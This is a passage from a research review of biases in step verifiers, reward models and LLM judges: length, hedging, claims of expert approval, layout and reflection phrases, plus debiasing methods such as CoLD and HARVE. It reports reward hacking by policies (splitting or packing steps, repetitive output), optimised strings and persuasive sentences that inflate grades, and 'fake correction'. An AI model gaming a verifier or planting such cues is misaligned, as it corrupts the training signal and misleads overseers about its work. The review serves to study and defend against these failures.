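Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, extended the study of length bias to step verifiers. They define this bias as the change in a step's score when its length varies but its meaning and correctness stay fixed. To measure it, they took three language models' solutions to MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) and GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems). They lengthened the steps by either repeating each one word for word or having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it more verbosely. They told DeepSeek-V3 to keep the number of steps the same and leave any mistakes in place.

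In one problem, the task is to find the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3), and the first step is to compute r = √(0² + 3²) = 3. The repeated version contains that step twice. The rewritten version puts the equation between a statement that r will be determined and a statement that simplifying gives 3. The researchers checked 300 rewrites by hand and found that 95.3% preserved the meaning.

The longer versions consistently received higher scores. The paper presents this result as two plotted distributions but doesn't give the average difference or name the verifier, so the size of the bias is unclear. Most of the numerical evidence comes from the results after the researchers corrected for length.

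Step length is also separate from the number of steps. *ScalePRM* described a policy that split simple operations into needless sub-steps, but found that under another reward rule the policy packed its whole solution into a single step.

### How CoLD corrects a score

CoLD (Counterfactually-Guided Length Debiasing) aims to subtract from a step's score the part due to its length alone. If a step scores 0.84 and its length accounts for 0.06, the corrected score is 0.78. Nobody can observe the length part directly, since that would require a step with the same surface and no content, so CoLD approximates it with two terms.

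The simpler term is a length penalty, αℓ(x), where ℓ(x) is the number of tokens in step x and α is a small constant. The best results came with α = 0.0001, so 100 extra tokens lower a step's score by 0.01.

The other term comes from a bias estimator, a language model of 0.5 billion parameters meant to pick up wordiness that a token count misses, such as redundant phrasing. If it received the original step, it might learn to judge correctness, and the correction would then remove useful information. To prevent this, the researchers add noise to its input. Every token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and they shift each number at random by up to 5. Neighbouring numbers usually stand for unrelated pieces of text, so the content becomes hard to recover while the token count stays the same. Without the noise, accuracy on solutions by Llama-3-70B fell from 49.2% to 47.2% on MATH500 and from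 73.8% to 71.4% on GSM-Plus.

Joint training fits the product of the verifier's and the estimator's outputs to the correctness labels. Two further terms in the loss separate their roles. One penalises any correlation between the verifier's scores and step length, and the other rewards correlation between the estimator's outputs and step length. A variant that needs less computation trains only the estimator and leaves an existing verifier unchanged.

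The corrected score is r* = r·σ(b) − c·σ(b) − αℓ, where r is the verifier's score, b is the estimator's output, σ is the sigmoid function and c is a constant the researchers set by hand. This simplifies to σ(b)(r − c) − αℓ, so the estimator scales the verifier's score as well as subtracting from it. The invented numbers below show the effect on two steps when α = 0.0001.

| Step (invented example) | Tokens | r | σ(b) | r* if c = 1.1 | r* if c = 0.7 |
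|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and sound | 40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.094 | 0.026 |
| Wordy and faulty | 120 | 0.84 | 0.40 | −0.116 | 0.044 |

The faulty step ranks above the sound one both before the correction and with c = 0.7, but with c = 1.1 the sound step ranks higher. Negative values are not a problem because only the order matters. Whenever r is greater than c, a larger σ(b) raises the corrected score, so the estimator has the opposite of its intended effect and only the penalty counteracts length.

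This matters in practice because c = 0.7 gave the best accuracy on solutions from one of the three models, MetaMath-Mistral-7B. CoLD ranks a solution by its lowest-scoring step, which may well score below 0.7, so the correction can still work on that step. But the formula does not work as explained for high-scoring steps.

### Accuracy and length after the correction

Zheng and colleagues tested the method by having a verifier choose among 16 solutions to each problem, eight originals and eight lengthened versions. The baseline was a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset. The table shows its results before and after the full correction, with length in tokens.

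| Model that wrote the solutions | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Length of chosen solution | GSM-Plus accuracy (%) | Length of chosen solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8 → 49.2 | 556 → 313 | 71.0 → 73.8 | 325 → 203 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 37.0 → 37.2 | 555 → 376 | 59.5 → 61.4 | 336 → 239 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 30.4 → 31.4 | 411 → 309 | 59.1 → 60.3 | 288 → 243 |

The chosen solutions became 15% to 44% shorter, but the test itself may have produced part of that drop. Suppose an original has 250 tokens and its lengthened copy has 500. A verifier with no length bias would score both equally and choose each half the time, so its choices would average 375 tokens. Even a tiny length penalty would make it choose the original every time, which would lower the average to 250 without changing the reasoning chosen.

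The accuracy gains are better evidence. A copy has the same answer as its original, so accuracy can rise only if the verifier chooses a different solution. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 4.4 percentage points. Accuracy on MATH500 also rose with stronger models, from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

On Llama's solutions, averaged over both problem sets, the baseline reached 57.9%. The penalty alone and the estimator alone each reached 58.2%, and the two together reached 60.1% with the verifier unchanged. Adding joint training brought this to 61.5%. It is not obvious why the penalty and the estimator help so much more together than separately.

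The correction can also lower accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues applied the simpler variant to EurusPRM-Stage1, a published step verifier, accuracy on MetaMath-Mistral-7B's solutions fell from 43.2% to 42.0% on MATH500 and from 65.4% to 64.8% on GSM-Plus. An excessive penalty, which favors the briefest reasoning, did more damage. With α = 0.1, accuracy on Llama's MATH500 solutions dropped to 38.8%, from 44.8% without the correction.

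On ProcessBench, which does not use lengthened copies, a verifier must find the first error in a solution. The CoLD verifier reached an average F1 of 60.9, compared with 56.5 for the verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same human labels. The correction for length does not seem to have made it worse at detecting errors.

### Two step verifiers that barely reacted

Tiwari and colleagues obtained a very different result in March 2026. They had GPT-4o edit solutions, including by adding or removing words, and measured how the scores of two open step verifiers changed.

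| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM: mean change (standard deviation) | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM: mean change (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |

These verifiers gave slightly lower scores both when words were added to a step and when words were removed. If they rewarded length, adding words should have raised the scores. Simple rephrasing lowered scores about as much, so the most likely cause is the rewriting itself. The researchers suggest that these verifiers have largely overcome the length bias of earlier reward models.

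The choice of verifier cannot fully explain the conflict with CoLD, because both papers use Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. When Zheng and colleagues corrected it on Llama's MATH500 solutions, the length of the chosen solutions fell from 595 to 331 tokens and accuracy rose from 45.0% to 49.0%. But they don't name the verifier in their direct comparison of scores, so the two score measurements may come from different models.

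The studies also differ in how steps were lengthened. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' examples, a faulty step divides 8x = 12 by 4 and concludes that x = 3. The wordier version keeps the mistake and is more than twice as long. They did not test word-for-word repetition, which might affect a verifier more. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that policies trained against two step-level verifiers earned rising rewards with long, repetitive output. But repetition cannot fully explain why longer steps score higher, because CoLD's plotted comparison used DeepSeek's rewrites. Some of those rewrites may have supplied a reason that the original step left out, and would then deserve a higher score.

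The difference in measures probably explains more of the gap. Tiwari and colleagues averaged changes in score, while the length of CoLD's chosen solutions depends only on which candidate ranks first. Because a lengthened copy is ranked against its original, even a tiny gain in score can determine which one is chosen. Averaging also obscures individual gains. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, the means and standard deviations imply that about 31% of the solutions with added words scored higher than before.

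Still, score gains in a minority of cases would not produce the consistent preference that Zheng and colleagues describe. To settle this, someone would have to run one named verifier on both kinds of lengthening and count how often the longer copy scores higher than the original, separately for sound and faulty steps. Until then, the evidence supports a length bias in some step verifiers but not a general one.

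### When length is real evidence

A verifier's sensitivity to length can be justified. Harder problems need longer solutions, and a terse step can leave out the operation that contains the error. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. If length carries information about correctness, removing its influence could make a verifier worse.

For single steps, the largest set of human labels shows hardly any such information. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) grouped 594,690 PRM800K steps by length and compared the human labels with verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They counted neutral steps as unsound.

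| Characters in step | Steps | Sound according to people (%) | Sound according to GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 93,250 | 90.4 | 80.3 |
| 50–100 | 253,448 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| 100–200 | 229,984 | 91.3 | 83.7 |
| 200–500 | 17,820 | 92.1 | 62.2 |
| 500–1,000 | 158 | 84.2 | 54.4 |

The share of sound steps in PRM800K stays between 90% and 92% for steps of up to 500 characters, so relying on length would hardly help a verifier trained on these labels. CoLD's baseline verifier was trained on PRM800K, so any bias it has towards long steps probably has another source.

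GPT-5-mini makes the opposite error and is far too harsh on long steps. Length may not be the only cause, because long steps tend to come late in a solution, and the model is also too harsh on late steps. In the last fifth of each solution, it rated 59.9% of steps sound, while people rated 92.1% sound.

For whole solutions, by contrast, length often does predict correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how well length alone separates right from wrong answers on MATH-500. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the values ranged from 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, as *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found on three datasets with versions of Qwen3-8B.

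How well length predicts correctness depends on the model that wrote the solution. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 was right on 93.3% of MATH-500 problems at the solution lengths where it was most accurate, but on only 44.4% in the longest tenth of its solutions. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy in the longest tenth was 84.4%, a few points below its peak. A verifier that learned to distrust long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 would therefore mark down many correct ones from Qwen3.

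Part of this signal comes from the difficulty of the problem. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models fail more often on problems with longer reference solutions (a rank correlation of 0.32). Difficulty doesn't help a verifier choose between candidates in Best-of-N, where they all answer the same problem. Length could still show that one attempt went badly, but then the cause of the failure should be visible in the text.

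To separate length from content, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled each of 25 models repeatedly on the same questions. They paired a short solution with one at least 1.5 times as long, and kept only pairs that a judge model found to follow the same plan of reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. When the plan was the same, the effect of length nearly vanished. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solutions were only half a percentage point less accurate on MATH-500.

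The purpose of the extra words mattered more than their number. Restatement and elaboration never distinguished the pairs the longer solution won from the pairs it lost, but checking the work did, at least in the reasoning models. A verifier can look for such checks directly instead of using length as a proxy.

### Separating length from content

A fair test for length bias has to vary whether the added words support the answer. In Tim's cable problem, one solution might state only that "Hulu and Disney Plus cost 16 dollars." A longer version might add that the pair costs 20 dollars before a 20% discount. A verifier could reasonably score that version higher because its calculation can be checked. Another version might add just as many words by repeating the original sentence, which provides no support. If the verifier raises its score equally for both longer versions, it is responding to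 length.

Researchers can also vary length independently of correctness. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs long correct answers with short wrong ones, and short correct answers with long wrong ones. A judge that prefers longer answers does well on the first kind of pair and badly on the second, while one that prefers shorter answers does the opposite.

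Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied a similar test to five reward models that score whole answers. For each GSM8K question, a model had to score a correct answer above a wrong one of about 184 words. The correct answer averaged 171 words in its concise form and 477 in its verbose form. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually scored the verbose version above the wrong answer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, penalised verbosity instead. The curation had apparently overcorrected, so these models could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

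Fein and colleagues require only that length make no difference to scores when correctness is fixed, so scores may still correlate with length overall. CoLD starts from the same definition, but its joint training penalises any overall correlation between score and length, including one that reflects real differences in correctness. This probably does little harm on PRM800K, where length and correctness are almost unrelated, but it could remove useful evidence on training data where they are related.

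It is also debatable whether repetition should leave a score unchanged. If the score measures only validity, repeating a true statement should not change it. But *PRMBench* (2025), a test set for step verifiers, requires them to flag redundant steps. CoLD's length penalty also favors the shorter of two steps, even when both are equally valid.

### A verifier that reads internal signals

*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Attention Process Reward Model (APRM), which scores a solution using the internal activations and attention maps of the model that wrote it, instead of the text. Attention maps record how strongly each token draws on the others. APRM gives a whole solution one score, and it was trained to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same question.

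The researchers tested whether the scores simply tracked length on 1,200 solutions from each of two Qwen3 models. Among correct solutions, the correlation was close to zero (−0.082 for the smaller model and −0.027 for the larger). Among incorrect solutions it was negative, so longer solutions tended to score lower. Separating the two groups is sensible because a link between length and errors could otherwise be mistaken for a length bias.

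A correlation near zero between length and score does not establish that length has no effect, because longer solutions may differ in other ways that offset a length bias. Only lengthening the same solution would rule this out. That test is harder for APRM than for a verifier that reads text, because added words also change the activations and attention maps from which APRM computes the score.

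## Confident wording, layout and signs of reflection

An answer's tone can change while its length and content stay almost the same. For example, "The first prime after 50 is 53" and "I'm not sure, but the first prime after 50 is 53" give the same number. Putting a box around the 53, or the words "wait, let me think" in front of it, doesn't affect whether it is correct. Most experiments on these cues used general-purpose judges, or reward models that score whole answers to all kinds of requests, and only a few used verifiers of reasoning.

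### Answers that express doubt

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, started with 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot to general-knowledge questions. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o then added either a confident phrase ("I am confident that") or a hedge ("I'm not sure"), and human annotators corrected unnatural edits. An LLM judge received the question, the reference answer and one version of the response, and labelled the response correct or incorrect. These judges did the same job as an answer checker, but they had no special training for it and the questions were not mathematical.

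The table shows how many of GPT-4's answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Correct, plain (%) | Correct, confident (%) | Correct, hedged (%) | Wrong, plain (%) | Wrong, confident (%) | Wrong, hedged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
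| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 |

Hedges made every judge except GPT-4-turbo accept fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. GPT-4o's false negative rate rose from 7.3% to 26.3%, while its false positive rate fell from 17.9% to 11.4%. The hedge thus worked much like a stricter cutoff, without making the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

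Confident phrases barely raised acceptance compared with plain statements, and often lowered it slightly. These judges therefore penalised doubt but did not reward confidence, perhaps because a plain statement already sounds certain.

The size of the penalty also depended on the answer's source. For the Bing chatbot's correct answers, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell only from 88.9% to 82.3%. Hedging hardly affected human judges, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 answers was 87.3% for both the plain and confident versions and 87.0% for the hedged version.

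Some of the hedges are so strong that a judge might treat them as a refusal to commit, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". This is especially likely if the judge is prompted to reject ambiguous solutions, as in Zhao and colleagues' test of empty replies. But milder hedges can also reverse a comparison. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

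### Removing hedges that belonged there

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark that tests the opposite edit. It has 1,203 pairs of responses, one sound and one flawed, in 13 categories. A reward model passes a pair if it scores the sound response higher, so guessing would pass 50% of pairs.

The hedge-removal category consists of 100 legal questions. Two attorneys drafted or revised the sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote them without words such as "likely", "generally" or "in most cases". Law students then reviewed the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. The two versions are almost equal in length, so length can't explain any difference in how verifiers judge them.

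Two other categories concern legal rather than mathematical reasoning. In one, the flawed response leaves out a required element of a legal test. In the other, it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Each column below is based on 70 test pairs.

| Reward model | Hedges removed: sound response preferred (%) | Element left out (%) | Burden of proof reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 71.4 | 58.6 | 88.6 |
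| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 74.3 | 45.7 | 87.1 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 21.4 | 67.1 | 100.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 75.7 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 57.1 | 58.6 | 100.0 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 40.0 | 57.1 | 100.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 62.9 | 68.6 | 100.0 |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 77.1 | 61.4 | 100.0 |

GRM-Llama-3.2 detected every reversal of the legal burden of proof, but it preferred the sound response in only 15 of the 70 hedge pairs. It usually gave a higher score to the unhedged response, whose certainty was unwarranted.

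These pairs differ in content as well as tone, because the hedges were accurate. "The tenant will win" claims more than "the tenant will likely win", and the facts may not support the stronger claim, so the answer without hedges is worse in content. This strengthens the finding for GRM-Llama-3.2, because the difference in content should have favored the hedged answer. For the models that scored above 70%, the test does not show whether tone had no effect or only less effect than content.

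All eight are general reward models, so it is only a hypothesis that the results apply to verifiers. A mathematics verifier is trained on correctness labels, and a worked solution seldom needs the word "likely".

### Claims of expert approval

Confident wording can also be a claim about the solution. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models grade deliberately wrong mathematics solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly".

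On six problem sets, the expert claim raised GPT-3.5-turbo's scores by 3.3% to 6.2%. Qwen2.5-72B's scores changed by between −1.3% and +2.7%, and GPT-4o's fell on five of the six sets. The largest rise from any single sentence was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19, when GPT-3.5-turbo was told that the method matched its past assessments. A claim that about 93% of people agreed with the solution lowered GPT-4o's scores on every set.

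The paper concludes that all the judges are vulnerable, but it averages the effects only over cases in which the score rose. It also compares each edited solution with the original instead of with a version that contains a neutral extra sentence, so persuasion may not have caused some of the smaller changes. It is arguably more worrying that, without any persuasion, the four judges with full results gave wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5.

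Asking the judge to reason before grading did not help. With Qwen2.5-14B, it tended to inflate grades further, because the judge incorporated the persuasive sentence into its justification. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced some effects but not others.

Claims of authority misled models more in a different task. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, had models choose among ten answers to mathematics questions and added a statement that lent authority to a wrong option. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 60% to 33% and GPT-4o's from 53% to 43%. DeepSeek-R1, which solved nearly all the problems, fell only from 94% to 91%. A judge that can work out the answer has less need to rely on a claim about it. This task is closer to answering a question than to verifying a solution, but verifiers may well be affected in the same way.

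### When doubt is honest

A penalty for hedging would make sense if writers hedged where they were more likely to be wrong. Suppose a writer is right in 90% of plain statements and 60% of hedged ones. A step verifier that cannot check a particular step should then score it lower if it contains a hedge. This reasoning does not apply to an answer checker, because it can compare the writer's answer directly with the reference answer, and a hedge adds no information about whether they match.

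*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that current models' hedges often fail to match their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether hedging could help readers spot errors. The researchers ranked responses by three measures of the model's confidence, including the probability it gave to its own answer being true, and reworded the least confident share to sound uncertain. If low confidence had identified the wrong answers, hedging only those responses should have helped raters most. But the benefit was small, and hedging every response was enough to achieve it.

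*Consistent but Miscalibrated* also describes a fine-tuning method that brings hedges closer to a model's real uncertainty, and *SELFDOUBT* (2026) measures uncertainty using the ratio of hedging to checking language in a model's reasoning. If such methods work well, hedges will become useful evidence about steps that a verifier cannot check.

### Boxes, headings and numbered steps

There is much less evidence on layout. A good test would take a wrong solution and add numbered steps, headings or a box around the answer without changing the wording. *The Format Tax* (2026) describes the reverse test, which removes the markup from a response and has the judge score both versions. A higher score for the plain text would show a bias against the markup. But the paper applies this test to GPT-5.2 as a judge of writing, and comparable tests of step verifiers are hard to find.

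The closest available measurements come from general reward models. RM-Bench pairs right and wrong answers in different styles, and in its hard set the wrong answer has more detail, more formatting or both. On the mathematics questions in this set, the eight reward models from Liu and colleagues scored the right answer higher in 31% to 70% of pairs, and four of the eight did worse than chance. Some of them evidently reward elaborate presentation of wrong mathematics, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of formatting from that of length.

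The evidence for step verifiers is weaker. Tiwari and colleagues used an optimiser to search for 100 tokens that would raise a verifier's score when added to flawed solutions. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork verifier, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the strings typically consisted of connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus" along with formatting tokens. The same method barely changed the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Skywork verifier and lowered those of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. An optimised string is not a normal layout, so this shows only that such tokens can raise the scores of one small verifier.

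*VeriGate* (2026) gives a more natural example. A policy trained on a step verifier's scores produced a neatly structured solution with a basic error, and the verifier still gave it a high score. This is a single example with no plain version for comparison, so it cannot show that the structure raised the score.

Developers sometimes include layout in the score on purpose. *FABSVer* (2026) reproduces an earlier verification prompt that assigns 1 to a correct boxed answer, −0.5 to a wrong boxed answer and −1 to any response without a box. A correct answer without a box therefore scores lower than a wrong answer in one. If a verifier trained on these scores favored boxed answers, it would be following the scoring rule rather than an accidental shortcut.

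Fixed rules can also reward presentation. In sample code from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a solution earns 1 point for a correct answer, 0.2 for containing "Step" or "Therefore", and 0.3 for stating a final answer in a recognisable form. A wrong solution can earn 0.5 for presentation alone. A recognised correct answer earns at least 1.3, so the rule never ranks a wrong answer above it. But training on this rule rewards a policy for adding these features to all its solutions. Once it does, they no longer help to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

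Layout can also keep a program from finding a correct answer. In *The Format Tax*, a program that extracted MATH-500 answers systematically missed correct ones inside unfamiliar markup, even after the researchers added algebraic matching. They therefore switched to a language model to check answers.

### "Wait, let me think about it"

Models trained to reason often write "wait" before they reconsider a step. Wang and colleagues tested whether such words influence a judge when no reconsideration follows. They had noticed that DeepSeek models tended to choose the second of two answers. On one set of human preference pairs, DeepSeek-R1 chose the better answer 60% of the time when it came first and 85% when it came second. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 39% and 93%.

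The researchers suspected that these models treat earlier text as reasoning and later text as its conclusion. They therefore inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek judges shifted towards the second answer. The researchers call this "superficial reflection bias". The paper shows the shift in a chart but does not discuss its size. DeepSeek-V3 also shifted, although it is not a specialised reasoning model, so the cause may be training data that the DeepSeek models share.

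This result is only weak evidence about verifiers. The pairs came from general preference data, and the phrase was not part of either answer. A verifier that scores one solution at a time also does not compare two answers, so it cannot prefer the later one. Even in paired comparisons, the underlying preference for later answers nearly disappeared on mathematics questions, where DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 97% in the ordinary order and 96% with the correct option last.

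Reasoning before a verdict can make a judge harder to sway. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges who reasoned first gave more consistent verdicts under every bias it tested, including position and verbosity. It did not test phrases that imitate reflection.

### How step verifiers score a corrected mistake

Step verifiers, by contrast, seem to accept solutions less often when they contain reflection. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) compared solutions that were correct at every step with solutions in which the model made a mistake and then corrected it. All of the solutions reached the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. Skywork's verifier accepted 93% and 59%, and Math-Shepherd's accepted 79% and 27%.

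The second set contains real errors, so this test does not isolate a superficial cue. Whether the lower scores are a fault depends on whether the verifier should judge the final answer or every step. If every step matters, Qwen's verifier did badly, because it accepted 88% of solutions that contained a faulty step.

Scores for single steps show a clearer problem. On 800 solutions with step labels, the Math-Shepherd and Skywork verifiers accepted only 38% and 35% of the correct steps. Qwen's verifier accepted 97% of them, but more than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training data that stops at the first error and so contains no correct steps after a wrong one.

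Reflection also adds errors to labels based on sampled continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that some faulty steps are labelled as good because the continuations went back and corrected them.

A policy can also add verification steps that don't check anything. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, took correct GSM8K solutions, changed the answer to a wrong one and searched for edits that raised the score. These edits included confident conclusions, authoritative mathematical wording and plausible "verification" steps. Their main finding was that, with added verification steps, the wrong solution outscored the correct original in 44 cases, by up to 0.294, when they averaged the step scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

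The averaging rule explains much of this, since high-scoring extra steps raise the average even when the error remains. When the lowest step score was used instead of the average, the search found only one successful case. No edit raised a second step verifier's score by more than 0.005. The weakness therefore comes from combining a verifier that gives high scores to empty checks with a rule that averages those scores.

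Real checks can still be good evidence, as Wang and Reid's comparison of long and short solutions showed. But reflective language is a poor sign that a model has corrected an error. *First Try Matters* (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and found that training on text rich in reflection improved their first answers but not their ability to correct errors. *FoE* (2026) distinguishes true correction from refusal to correct and "fake correction". When the researchers prompted models about early errors, fake correction and refusal became the main responses in solutions after the first.

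A controlled test could give a verifier three versions of the same faulty step, one followed by a real check, one followed only by the phrase "wait, let me check", and one with nothing added. If the step with the bare phrase scored higher than the step alone, the verifier would be responding to the wording.

### Editing the scoring layer

HARVE, the method that gives Liu and colleagues' paper its name, is meant to remove such preferences without retraining the model. A reward model represents the prompt and response as a final internal state h, a list of 1,000 to 6,000 numbers. Its last layer multiplies each number by the matching weight in a list w and adds up the results to get the score, r = w·h.

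For each category of flaw, the method takes the training pairs in which the model scored the flawed response higher. It subtracts the sound response's internal state from the flawed response's and averages the differences. This average is a direction in the space of internal states, roughly the change that wrongly raised the score. The method combines the directions from the three or four categories on which the model did worst, which always included hedge removal. If P is the projection onto these directions, the new weights are w − αPw, where α sets the strength of the edit.

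In an invented example, the internal state has two numbers, one for unwarranted confidence and one for soundness, with weights of 0.5 and 1. A sound answer at (0, 1) scores 1.0, and a confident flawed one at (2, 0.4) scores 1.4. Setting α = 1 reduces the first weight to zero, and the scores become 1.0 and 0.4. Setting α = 1.25 makes that weight −0.125, so confidence now lowers the score, and the flawed answer gets 0.15. The chosen values of α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so in every edited model, the features that had raised the score now lowered it.

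The table shows how often each model preferred the better response before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Edited categories (%) | Other categories (%) | RM-Bench mathematics, hard set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 54.3 → 57.7 |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 69.7 → 68.2 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 36.2 → 28.9 |
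| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 62.5 → 62.8 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 30.9 → 52.9 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 39.2 → 40.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 36.8 → 43.0 |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 67.9 → 67.0 |

The edited categories improved by 15 to 36 percentage points, and the edit beat fine-tuning on the same pairs for every model. The paper does not report hedge removal separately after the edit, but GRM-Llama-3.2's average over hedge removal and two related categories rose to 89.5%. Even if the model reached 100% on the other two, it must have preferred the hedged answer in at least 68% of pairs, up from 21%.

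The side effects are larger than the paper's summary suggests. The other categories declined for three of the eight models, although the summary states that they improved for all eight. Three models also got worse on hard mathematics, where GRM-Llama-3.2 lost more than 7 points. The researchers also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so these tests are not fully independent.

The edit's success is evidence that, by the last layer, the features that mislead the model lie along a few directions that its weights reward. It does not show which earlier layers compute these features or identify a single direction for confidence. Liu and colleagues also estimated a general "style" direction from the difference between long sound answers and short ones. Removing only that direction lowered performance on the edited categories by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the part of each flaw's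 direction not shared with the style direction raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7.

The directions may contain more than the intended flaw. GPT-5-mini wrote every flawed response in the edited categories, so the average difference could include traces of its writing style. The test pairs for these categories came from the same process. Some models improved on RM-Bench, which suggests that the directions capture something more general, but others got worse, so this is not reliable.

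The method is not limited to general reward models. The same edit could be made to a discriminative verifier that computes its score as a weighted sum of its final internal state, as Cobbe and colleagues' did, given pairs in which it scores a confident wrong solution above a plain correct one. A generative verifier that writes out a check before its verdict has no single scoring layer of this kind.

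## Step verifiers that reward fluent but wrong reasoning

Experiments on tone and layout change how text reads without changing its reasoning. Verifiers can also be tested by breaking the reasoning while keeping the text equally fluent, which should make a good verifier lower its score sharply. Tiwari and colleagues made both kinds of edit and concluded that current step verifiers are "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. Their measurements show that two leading open verifiers miss some serious errors, but are much weaker evidence that fluent writing is the cause.

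### Eight edits to the same solutions

The researchers built PRM-BiasBench by having GPT-4o produce thousands of edited copies of solutions from ProcessBench. Four of the eight types of edit preserve the meaning. The other four swap the question, change its numbers, remove it, or add a false assumption to the solution. As before, ΔR is the score after the edit minus the score before it.

The 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM scored the solutions. A solution's overall score was its lowest step score with Qwen's verifier and the score of its last step with Skywork's.

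| Edit | Example | Qwen: mean ΔR (standard deviation) | Skywork: mean ΔR (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Compute the sum of the first three terms" becomes "Add the initial three numbers together" | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More or fewer words | A step grows or shrinks but keeps its calculation | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) and −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | Josh's total of 4 apples comes before the two numbers that make it up | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
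| Swapped question | A solution about Jeff's walk to work appears under a question about a rope | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Changed numbers | Jeff's work is now 8 miles away in the question but still 3 miles in the solution | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Injected assumption | A solution about a remainder gains "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
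| Removed question | The verifier receives only the solution | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

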